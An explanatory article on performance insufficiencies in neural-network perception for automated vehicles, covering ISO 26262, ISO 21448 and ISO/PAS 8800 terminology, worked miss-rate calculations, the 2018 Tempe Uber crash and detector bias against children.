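# Performance insufficiencies in trained perception models: triggering conditions, and why software error-detection methods miss them

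## What is a performance insufficiency, and how does it differ from a coding fault?

A performance insufficiency is a limit on a technical system's capability that contributes to a hazard under some conditions, even though no part of the system is broken. The term comes from road vehicle safety engineering. Performance insufficiencies matter most in vehicles that rely on a trained perception model, which is software, usually a neural network, that has learned from examples to turn camera, radar or laser data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 30 m ahead". Safety engineers have much longer experience with coding faults, which are mistakes in program code that make the software deviate from its specification. The two can look the same to a bystander, but they require different work.

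A pedestrian detector can fail because of a coding fault or a performance insufficiency. Suppose its network gives each pedestrian's position as an offset from the car's path, and a short routine uses the offset to place a box on a map of the road ahead. With a coding fault, a programmer typed a minus sign instead of a plus in that routine, so a pedestrian two metres to the left of the path appears on the map two metres to the right. With a performance insufficiency, all the code is correct, but the detector misses a man crossing in a reclining wheelchair, pushing himself backwards with one foot. The training images contained nobody who looked or moved like that.

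### Where the model's behaviour comes from

A neural network is a long formula. It takes an image as an array of numbers, multiplies these by other numbers (the weights), adds up the products, passes the sums through simple fixed functions, and repeats this through many layers. Programmers write the code for these calculations, but supervised training sets the weights, of which a detector typically has millions.

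People first label a large set of images, drawing a box around every pedestrian. Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights w and runs the network f on the labelled images. A loss function ℓ measures how far each output lies from the label y, and the average over all n examples is

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

The training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower L, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the step size. After many thousands of these steps, the engineers freeze the weights and install the network in the vehicle.

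The man in the reclining wheelchair contributes no term to that sum, so training did not directly shape the output for his image. Nobody decided what that output would be; it results from weights tuned to other people. It may well be right, because networks often cope with people unlike any in their training images.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that listing the correct output for every possible input is infeasible for all but trivial applications, so training data take the place of a detailed specification. Even "detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't say what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the body may be hidden, or how many wrong frames in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Engineers can and should answer those questions in writing, but they cannot write down which arrays of pixel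 values show a person. The training examples have to supply that information, so a gap in them acts like a gap in the specification, except that nobody can find it by reading.

### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers commonly trace an accident from fault to error to failure, using a dependability model that Avizienis and colleagues published in 2004 and that Burton takes as a starting point. A fault puts the system into an erroneous state, which is the error. If nothing stops the error, it leads to a failure, in which the system no longer does what it is meant to do. Engineers can prevent failures by removing faults or by keeping errors from spreading. In the first case above, the minus sign is the fault, the misplaced box is the error, and the car not braking is the failure.

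ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the ISO 26262 standard, defines a fault as an "abnormal condition" that can cause an element to fail. It defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has manifested.

The wheelchair case fits these definitions badly. The report of an empty road is an error because it differs from the truth, but the fault is hard to find. The program and chip are in exactly the state their makers intended, so nothing is abnormal, and without a fault the definition of failure does not apply either. Under a note to the definition of error, however, errors can arise from unforeseen operating conditions as well as from faults. Burton builds on this note to change the start of the chain, where limits in the training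 data or the model's architecture now cause insufficiencies and certain inputs uncover them.

### What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) names two sources of such risk. Random hardware failures happen when a component wears out or a memory cell flips. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design, code or production, such as the minus sign error. The first edition, from 2011, stated that the standard did not address nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it. ISO dropped that sentence in 2018, but the standard still did not address nominal performance.

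ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, fills that gap. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road while an assistance system steers. ISO explains that the second standard is needed because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it. A car with the wheelchair gap does not deviate from what its makers intended, but the intended functionality is itself inadequate. The overview table in ISO 21448 has a separate row for the insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence. The draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), did not have this row.

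The term "functional insufficiency" covers both specification insufficiencies and performance insufficiencies. A specification insufficiency is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as one that defines the following distance poorly or omits an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a radar's short range or a lack of computing power. These examples come from *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024), which applied the standard to a motion planner for motorway driving. The 2021 draft used the name "performance limitation", which still appears in the literature.

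Under the standard, a limitation is an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour. A detector that overlooks garden gnomes has a limitation, but not an insufficiency as long as this endangers nobody. If it is not yet known whether a limitation contributes to hazardous behaviour, ISO's draft calls it a "potential functional insufficiency".

The wheelchair gap could be either kind of insufficiency. If the developers' written requirements for the training data never mentioned wheelchair users, it looks like a specification insufficiency, much like the uncommon road sign. If the requirements did mention them and the detector still misses some, it is a performance insufficiency. The boundary is less clear for a trained model because the training data partly specify what the model should do. The classification makes little difference to the choice of standard, since ISO 21448 covers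 both.

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The insufficiency is always present, and the triggering condition exposes it. In an example from Conrad and Schildbach, the insufficiency is a radar field of view too narrow for bends, and the triggering condition is a slower car ahead in a bend. For the pedestrian detector, the man's posture and his backward movement would qualify.

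The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. Conrad and Schildbach's planner has a narrow ODD. It covers German motorways at speeds up to 130 km/h, with air temperatures between −20 and +50 °C and wind below about 74 km/h, and it excludes pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles driving backwards. The ODD defines which triggering conditions the developers are responsible for, but excluded conditions can still occur, such as when someone gets out of a broken-down car on a motorway.

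### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The examples below are invented for the pedestrian detector.

| Area | Known? | Hazardous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show reliable detection |
| 2 | yes | yes | Tests show that the detector loses people in front of a low sun |
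| 3 | no | yes | A man crosses backwards in a reclining wheelchair, which nobody has tried |
| 4 | no | no | Somebody crosses on stilts, which nobody has tried either, and the detector would cope |

Conrad and Schildbach describe the aim as reducing the hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Handling the known ones (area 2) is ordinary engineering because engineers can work through a list, but there is no list of the unknown ones (area 3). Before a test, nobody can tell whether an untried scenario, such as the wheelchair or the stilts, belongs in area 3 or in area 4, which holds the unknown scenarios that are not hazardous.

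The areas partly describe what the developers know, so a scenario can change area while the vehicle stays the same. A test that uncovers the wheelchair gap moves it from area 3 to area 2 because the hazard is now known, but the car is no safer until somebody acts on the finding.

### Fault and insufficiency compared

The most obvious difference is that the misplaced box contradicts the routine's specification, while a missed detection may not contradict any requirement. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives a requirement that a stop-sign detector shall correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. A single missed frame does not breach this requirement. If the figure is read as an average over all frames, missing a sign completely may not breach it either. A car at 50 km/h takes just under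 six seconds to cover 80 metres, so a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 170 frames of each sign. A detector that finds nineteen signs in every frame but never finds the twentieth, which is behind a hedge, scores 95%, and the car drives through the junction without stopping. Hawkins has the system architect set the number of frames needed for each sign, so the figure is presumably not meant as an average, but the wording permits that reading.

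More careful specification can turn some insufficiencies into violations of a requirement, though it does not make them easier to locate. Burton suggests limiting the number of successive errors, or requiring errors to be spread evenly over the classes of input. A detector that never finds a sign behind a hedge would then violate a written requirement.

A coding fault has a specific location in the code. The minus sign is in one line of one file, and the version history probably shows who typed it. The wheelchair gap can't be traced to a line of code, because the network runs the same multiplications and additions for a person it detects and for a person it misses, and only the numbers differ. It can't be traced to one bad weight either, because most weights affect the output for a great many images. The weights formally resemble what ISO's vocabulary calls calibration data, which are parameter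 values that engineers apply after building the software, such as the idle speed of an engine. But engineers choose an idle speed for a reason they can defend, while nobody chose the weights one by one.

Both kinds of defect are repeatable. The box routine puts the box on the wrong side whenever it gets the same offset, and the frozen network normally misses the same man whenever it gets the same image. The difference is that an engineer who finds the minus sign can work out every affected input without running anything, namely all pedestrians with an offset other than zero. Nobody can deduce from one missed image which others the network will miss, because the cause could be the chair, the backward movement, the colour of the man's coat against the hedge, or all of these together. Finding out requires varying these factors and testing the network on the results. The contrast is not perfect,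 since some coding faults are also hard to predict. ISO's vocabulary notes that timing irregularities can produce intermittent faults.

The two differ more sharply in how they are repaired. The programmer changes one character and reruns the tests for that routine and the routines that depend on it. To improve detection of people in wheelchairs, engineers collect and label new images and train the model again. Retraining can change every weight, and with them the output for people the old version detected reliably, so the whole detector needs testing again. Manufacturers can also reduce the risk without retraining. The measures in ISO 21448 include modifying the system, restricting the function and handing control back to the driver. A manufacturer might add a second sensor or keep the car out of town centres, though the model itself would be no better at detecting the man.

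That leaves the question whether one can get rid of the thing altogether. Burton writes the ideal as a contract:

∀i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A about the operating domain, the output of the system M satisfies the guarantees G. For a routine of a few lines a programmer can often prove a statement of this form. For a perception system, Burton argues, nobody will in practice prove it over all inputs, and a weaker condition takes its place:

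P( G holds | A holds ) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest tolerable probability that the system meets its guarantees. The release decision thus accepts in advance some probability that the system will not meet them. Large conventional programs also ship with undiscovered faults, so the outcomes may not differ much, but the aims do. Developers can work to a rule that every known safety-related fault in code must be corrected before release, whereas a rule that allowed no known missed detections would prevent the release of any perception model.

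The distinction is less fundamental than the existence of two standards suggests. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. Like a systematic fault, the wheelchair gap dates from development, recurs under the same circumstances and is present in every car with the same software. ISO separates the two because the measures against them differ. That is a good practical reason, but some cases will be borderline because the distinction depends on the remedies.

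### ISO/PAS 8800 and the borderline cases

A car with a trained model needs both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a step below a full international standard. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the vehicle's AI elements. An output insufficiency is a component's wrong or missing output when a triggering condition activates an insufficiency, as with the man in the wheelchair. The minus sign causes a systematic error. A flipped bit in the memory that holds the weights causes a random hardware error, even if its only effect is that the detector misses the same man, because the weights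 are no longer the ones the engineers approved.

This vocabulary may change. In July 2026 ISO began a study for a new working draft of ISO 21448. In October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a planned 8800 series. The scope of Part 1 mentions only "AI errors".

Wrong labels are the most common of the cases that are hard to classify as either a fault or an insufficiency. In Hawkins's example, people label the images mostly by hand, under a written rule that the box must contain the entire sign, even where something hides part of it. A box that stops at the edge of a branch breaks the rule. Like a coding fault, this error is in a single record that a checker can find and correct. But training blends that record with thousands of others, so its effect is a slight tendency somewhere in the weights. A wrong label can also do more harm than a missing image.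 If labellers leave wheelchair users unlabelled because they do not think of them as pedestrians, the loss function penalises the network for every wheelchair user it finds. It seems most accurate to call a wrong label a fault in the data that causes an insufficiency in the model.

Another case that is hard to classify arises before the image reaches the network. In Hawkins's detector, a preparatory stage evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. Suppose the training team resized its images with one method and the vehicle's software uses another. Each program may meet its own specification, yet the network receives images that differ subtly from all those it was trained on. If a document required identical processing, one of the two teams has made a coding fault, and an engineer can find it by running the same raw image through both programs and comparing the results.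 If no document did, the same defect counts as an insufficiency of specification. In either case, under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should identify the differences between the development environment and the environment where the model will run, and evaluate how they could affect the safety requirements.

A similar question arises when engineers compress a network to fit a vehicle's chip, often by storing each weight as one of 256 levels instead of a finely graded decimal number. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart, and rounding moves a weight by up to 0.004. Over millions of weights these shifts mostly cancel out, but the network's confidence in a pedestrian may still drop from 0.51 to 0.49, below a detection threshold of 0.50, so that the pedestrian is no longer reported. The rounding met its specification, so this is a performance insufficiency,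 and it affects pedestrians who were already hard to detect. It would be a coding fault if an overflow in the conversion tool had turned a large positive weight into a negative one. A draft of ISO/PAS 8800 that ISO circulated in August 2024 lists parameter optimisation under the target execution environment, next to an analysis for differences. The natural check is to run both versions on the same images, which shows how far the outputs differ, but an engineer still has to judge whether rounding alone explains the difference.

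Under ISO/PAS 8800, a flawed dataset as a whole mostly does not count as a fault. According to Hawkins, developers have to analyse their data for "dataset insufficiencies", their root causes and their potential to violate safety requirements, while "classic systematic faults" remain with ISO 26262. The word "classic" suggests that the drafters allowed for newer kinds of systematic fault. *The application of artificial intelligence in functional safety*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, leans the other way in its wording, with a section on "Avoiding systematic errors due to data".

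Hawkins's dataset shows the difference between the two terms. It held about 52,000 images of traffic signs in 43 classes, all from German roads, for a car that was to drive in Britain. The developers removed the signs that do not occur on British roads. They then counted the images against a table of weather and lighting conditions, found too few with heavy rain, and added synthetic ones. The shortage of rain did not make any single image wrong, so someone could have checked every record without noticing it. It appeared only when the developers compared the whole collection with the conditions in which the car would drive. "Insufficiency" is the better word for that sort of defect. A sign with the wrong label is a fault in the older sense, because it breaks a rule and a checker can find and correct it without touching the other records.

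## How does a condition in the input lead to a hazard?

An insufficiency can remain in a detector for years without hurting anyone. The detector that can miss people in wheelchairs causes no trouble until a man in a reclining wheelchair crosses the road. Even then, the car may stop because a radar picks up the chair or the detector finds him a few frames later. Burton's causal model traces how a limit in a trained model leads to an unsafe action, and engineers have some way to prevent that outcome at every step.

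### From cause to harm

The chain starts with a cause in the training data or the architecture, which leaves an insufficiency in the model. Engineers can address both the cause and the insufficiency during design. Burton lists a balanced training set as a remedy for missed detections caused by poor generalisation. For missed detections caused by oversensitivity to tiny changes in the image, the remedy is adversarial training, which means training the network on images altered to fool it.

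Some insufficiencies will remain after this, but they have no effect until a triggering condition occurs. If low sun is the trigger, a manufacturer can keep the car off the road when the sun is low, or make it drive more slowly. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried excluding conditions for a publicly available camera detector. They sorted driving images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and found the detector unreliable in two of them. One group consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. They excluded both groups from the operational design domain, which still covered 87% of their validation images. The car must then recognise the excluded conditions when it meets them.

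When a triggering condition meets an insufficiency, the model's output is wrong, but the error doesn't always create a hazard. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that has never encountered a certain road sign requiring drivers to stop. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the car stops and the error is harmless. The paper also notes that different triggers can produce the same wrong output, and that each may need its own remedy. For example, a network can miss a stop sign because the design is new, or because somebody has stuck a confusing pattern nearby. Adding more pictures of new signs won't fix the error caused by the pattern.

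Post-processing software checks, filters or combines the model's outputs before they reach the brakes. A tracker, for example, links detections of the same object from frame to frame and keeps the object on the map for a while when the detector loses it. Burton uses the term "safety-related failure" only when post-processing compensates too little for a wrong output, so that the system can take an unsafe action. Scattered errors are fairly easy to filter out, but consecutive ones are harder.

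Missed detections are also harder to catch than false ones, because they leave the software nothing to check. A false detection can be implausible, as when a "pedestrian" jumps five metres between two frames. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for laser-based detectors, calls missed detections silent failures because the planning software receives no explicit sign that anything is missing. Another sensor can help, such as a radar that reports an object where the camera network found none. But Burton warns that some missed detections may have no effective countermeasure during operation, in which case they have to be addressed entirely through design.

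An unsafe action causes harm only in some situations. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left. If its perception system misses an oncoming car, it may pull out too early, but a crash follows only if the oncoming driver cannot stop. A supervising driver or a separate emergency brake can also prevent the crash at this point, but these are the last barriers and have very little time to work.

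### Turning "detect a pedestrian" into a requirement

Engineers need a more exact requirement than "detect a pedestrian" to determine when a wrong output becomes dangerous. Burton proposes that the system correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, with a detection rate high enough and a position error small enough to avoid collisions. The range, N and the tolerances have no fixed values because they depend on the vehicle.

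The distance at which a system must detect a pedestrian depends on the vehicle's speed and braking. For SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) requires recognition whenever the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds, which is about 56 metres at 50 km/h. The developers checked this threshold against braking distances at various speeds. Salay and colleagues cite a position error tolerance of 50 centimetres from earlier work on pedestrian crossings. The requirements also need a numerical limit on occlusion, since no detector can find a person who is completely hidden behind a van.

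An invented requirement for a town car might then read: "In daylight or under street lighting, at up to 50 km/h, the system shall locate, to within 50 centimetres, every pedestrian who is 14 to 56 metres ahead and at least half visible, and shall never miss such a pedestrian in ten successive frames."

This has the form of Burton's safety contract, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)). The assumptions A cover the lighting, the speed, the distance and how much of the body is visible. The guarantees G cover the position error and the limit on misses. Each input i has to be a run of ten images, because a single image can't show whether the system has stayed within the limit on misses.

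The arrow means that the contract holds whenever A is false, whatever the system does. If the developers exclude low sun from A, the detector can miss everybody in low sun without breaking the contract, so something else must keep the car from driving in those conditions. SMIRK's requirement likewise applies only to objects that the radar has reported, so it does not cover a pedestrian whom the radar misses.

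### Ten misses in a row

The limit of ten frames comes from simple mechanics, as another invented example shows. A car drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its detector processes ten frames a second. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van 28 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres, so the car can cover the other 14 before it has to brake. That takes one second, or ten frames. One detection is enough to start the brakes, and ten misses in a row lead to a collision. (The example ignores the delay in the brakes.)

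Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 5% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance of missing the pedestrian in ten frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If low sun raises the miss rate to 90%, that chance becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An 18-fold increase in the miss rate raises the chance of a collision more than three-trillion-fold, because the factor of 18 is multiplied in once for each of the ten frames.

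If 1 encounter in 1,000 happens in low sun, the average miss rate is

0.999 × 5% + 0.001 × 90% ≈ 5.1%

and the chance of a collision per encounter is

0.999 × 0.05¹⁰ + 0.001 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.00035

or about 1 in 2,900. Anyone who puts the average of 5.1% into the formula for ten misses gets roughly 1 in 9 trillion, which is too low by a factor of three billion. Practically all of the danger comes from a condition that moves the average by a tenth of a percentage point.

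Looking through the misses one by one would not quickly reveal the effect of low sun either. In a test set of 100,000 frames with the same proportions, the detector misses the pedestrian about 5,085 times, and only 90 of those misses are in low sun. An engineer who investigated the most common causes first would get to low sun late, if at all.

The assumption that misses are independent affects the collision rate even more than the sun does. If misses cluster, as they did for the stop sign behind the hedge, the detector might miss 1 pedestrian in 20 in every frame and the others in none. A 5% miss rate would then mean a collision in 1 encounter in 20. A 5% miss rate on a test report is therefore compatible with a collision rate anywhere from 1 in 20 encounters to 1 in 10 trillion. Real detectors lie somewhere in between, because the sun, the pedestrian's coat and the hedge behind it change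 little in a tenth of a second.

Averages can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) note that the usual metrics count a pedestrian missed at 500 metres the same as one missed directly in front of the car, even though a car travelling at 30 km/h would take a minute to reach the distant pedestrian. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the ordinary loss functions used in training also weight every example equally, whereas risk depends on severity as well as frequency.

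Salay and colleagues worked through a real case of this kind with PointPillars, a detector for laser-scanner data, and a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. They split the probability of a crash into factors:

P(crash) = P(crash | scenario, misses) × P(misses | scenario) × P(scenario)

The middle factor is a sum over conditions that affect perception, each weighted by how often it occurs, as in the low-sun example. At ten frames a second, the tracker drops the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses. Simulation and a physical model showed that, in the worst case, another 0.48 seconds without braking leads to a crash. That adds five frames, for a total of 14 misses.

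On public test data recorded in clear summer weather, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Crowded scenes still account for almost 90% of the final risk bound, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. After allowing for sampling error, the upper limits on the miss rate are 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11% for crowded ones. At these limits, the probability of missing the vehicle in 14 or more of the 55 frames of the longest approach is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 for crowded ones. Testing on more frames from crowded streets might lower the bound a lot without any change to the detector.

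The overall bound is about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. The calculation assumes one approach every 500 metres, so this would allow a crash every 5,000 kilometres. No manufacturer could accept that rate, but the bound is cautious because it counts any 14 misses as a crash, even when they are scattered and the tracker would have bridged them.

However, the bound isn't cautious in treating misses as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame too. If only 1 stopped car in 1,000 were that unusual, the crash rate would be about ten times the bound. When Salvi and colleagues reused the scenario for their camera detector, they avoided the problem by counting every missed frame as a crash. Their bound is 5.1 in 10,000 per frame, more than 2,000 times the earlier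 bound of about 2 in 10 million. It is safe to assume but too high to be much use for deciding on a release.

Post-processing can also increase the risk. Many systems require several detections before they accept an object, so that a single false one does not trigger the brakes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives a formula for a sign detector. If confirmation requires at least x detections in n frames, then n − x + 1 misses prevent it. When the rule is three detections in ten frames, eight misses are enough, consecutive or not. For the invented car, this rule raises the chance of a collision in low sun from 35% to 93%. In ordinary light the chance rises to about 1 in 600 million, which is still negligible, so a team that tuned the rule in ordinary light would see fewer false alarms and no drawback.

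### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the system's data. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

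| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser scanner) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
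| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Unlike in the examples above, the system detected the woman as an object 5.6 seconds before impact, while driving at 71 km/h, and tracked her until the crash. A metric that measured only whether the detector had found something at her position would have recorded a success. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk into its lane.

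Tracking normally evens out a detector's errors, but here it magnified them because of how the software used the classifications. To predict a path, the software combined an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It treated an object with no history and no goal as static. Each change of classification therefore discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. When a classification of vehicle or bicycle lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software applied the goal for that class and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

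*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a later simulation study, found a similar effect. The car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and the controller treated it as newly detected when it returned. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the motorway runs ended in a collision. The study concerns deliberate attacks on the sensor, but a controller cannot distinguish an attack from other causes of an object's disappearance.

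Uber's system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second to verify the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. Uber had introduced this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. It was also designed not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. After the pause, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

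NTSB's findings can be sorted fairly well by the terms of ISO 21448, though NTSB does not do this itself. The unstable classification of a woman with a bicycle at night looks like a performance insufficiency, with her appearance and perhaps the darkness as the triggering condition. This is uncertain because NTSB at one point attributes the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk, which would make it a design issue. Elsewhere, however, NTSB writes that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and might predict a crossing from their speed if the label stayed constant.

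The rest of the software's behaviour points to specification insufficiencies. The designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. They had also decided to drop the tracking history, to pause before emergency braking and not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. As far as the investigation shows, the code implemented these decisions correctly, so it would have passed a check against its specification.

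Uber later changed all four decisions. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018 and reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new software contained other changes, so we cannot tell from it how much the tracking history alone would have helped.

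The last barriers to the crash failed for human and organisational reasons. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator did not monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. The investigators also found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and that Uber had done little to address this. The company seldom reviewed the videos of its operators, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

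Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the braking on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

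A pedestrian in the middle of the road was also a known scenario. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and operator training covered such encounters. Under ISO 21448, the crossing belonged in area 2, which contains known hazardous scenarios, and Uber had left the operator to handle it.

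## How do limited training data and a changing environment produce insufficiencies?

Burton's causal chain starts with a cause in the training data or the architecture. Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen possible causes, which they call safety concerns. Three stem from the open world in which cars drive, four from the data, four from the nature of neural networks and three from the way developers evaluate a model.

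Splitting perception into parts helps show where such causes take effect. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) represents perception as a triangle whose corners are a real-world situation, the sensor data it produces, and the concept the system should report. A definition links the concept to the world. The paper's definition of a pedestrian, for example, includes people in the road but excludes riders and anyone inside a vehicle. Sensors turn the situation into data, and the perception algorithm derives the concept from that data.

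A trained model needs two of these triangles, one for development and one for operation. During development, people choose situations, record them, label the recordings and train a model on them. In operation, the model interprets new, unlabeled recordings. Czarnecki and Salay place seven sources of uncertainty on this double triangle: an unclear concept, gaps in the recorded situations, situations that partly hide the object, sensor limits, inconsistent labels, the model itself, and differences between development and operation. All but the last can produce insufficiencies even if the world never changes.

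### Conditions too rare to appear in the data

Suppose a condition within the operational design domain (ODD), such as a man in a reclining wheelchair, occurs in 1 of 100,000 frames. The developers collect 100,000 frames, each drawn independently of the others. They can expect one frame with the wheelchair, but the chance that they get none at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np) = e^(−1) ≈ 37%

with p = 1/100,000 and n = 100,000. To push that chance below 1%, they need about 460,000 frames, and even then they can expect fewer than five examples.

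Driving data are much worse than this, because cameras record video and many frames show the same scene. A man who crosses slowly in front of a waiting car may stay in view for 20 seconds, which is 200 frames at ten frames a second. At 200 frames per clip, the 100,000 frames amount to 500 clips, or less than three hours of driving. If the wheelchair stays in view for the whole of any clip it appears in, the chance that it is absent from all 500 rises to 0.99999⁵⁰⁰, or 99.5%. In the other 0.5% of cases, the developers get 200 frames of it, all showing the same man in the same chair and the same light.

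Correlated frames distort testing too. Willers and colleagues point out that developers record in sequences and often drive the same streets several times. If one frame goes into the training set and its neighbour into the test set, the test partly measures memorization. Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, avoids this by including each city in only one set.

A single condition this rare adds little risk, but there may be thousands of them. If 1,000 different conditions each occur in 1 of 100,000 independent frames, a dataset of 100,000 frames will lack about 370 of them. On the road, about 1 in 270 frames will then contain one of the missing conditions. Many of these conditions will do no harm, since a network often processes inputs correctly even when they differ from its training data. But Willers and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell in advance which conditions are hard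 for the network, because people judge difficulty by the content of a scene, while the network responds to pixel values.

### Children and other under-represented groups

Driving datasets contain few children, even though children are common on many streets. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians in four public datasets and found only 591 children, or 3%. The eight existing detectors they ran on the images missed, on average, 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The miss rate was higher for children in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of them.

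The contrast between children and adults was sharper than average for the best detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which missed about 5% of the adults but more than a quarter of the children. At night, the average miss rates across all eight detectors rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults, though the night images include only about 70 of the labelled children. The detectors missed women and men equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

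One explanation for the age gap is that children are scarce in the training data. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found higher miss rates for children in all 24 of the best methods of its day. It notes that under-15s make up only 18% of the French population and are at school during working hours, when recording cars are likely to be out. The other explanation is that children are smaller. A person of height H at distance d appears f·H/d pixels tall, where f depends on the lens and the sensor. With f = 1,000, an adult of 1.75 metres is 50 pixels tall at 35 metres. A child of 1.10 metres reaches 50 pixels only at 22 metres, and a car at 50 km/h covers the 13 metres in between in about 0.9 seconds. The town car in the earlier example would lose almost all of the one second it had before it needed to brake.

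The two explanations call for different remedies. More training images of children would help if the problem is scarcity, but distant children would still look small without a higher-resolution camera. Li and colleagues showed that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but this doesn't settle how much each cause contributes. Comparing detection rates for children and adults of the same height in the image would help separate the two.

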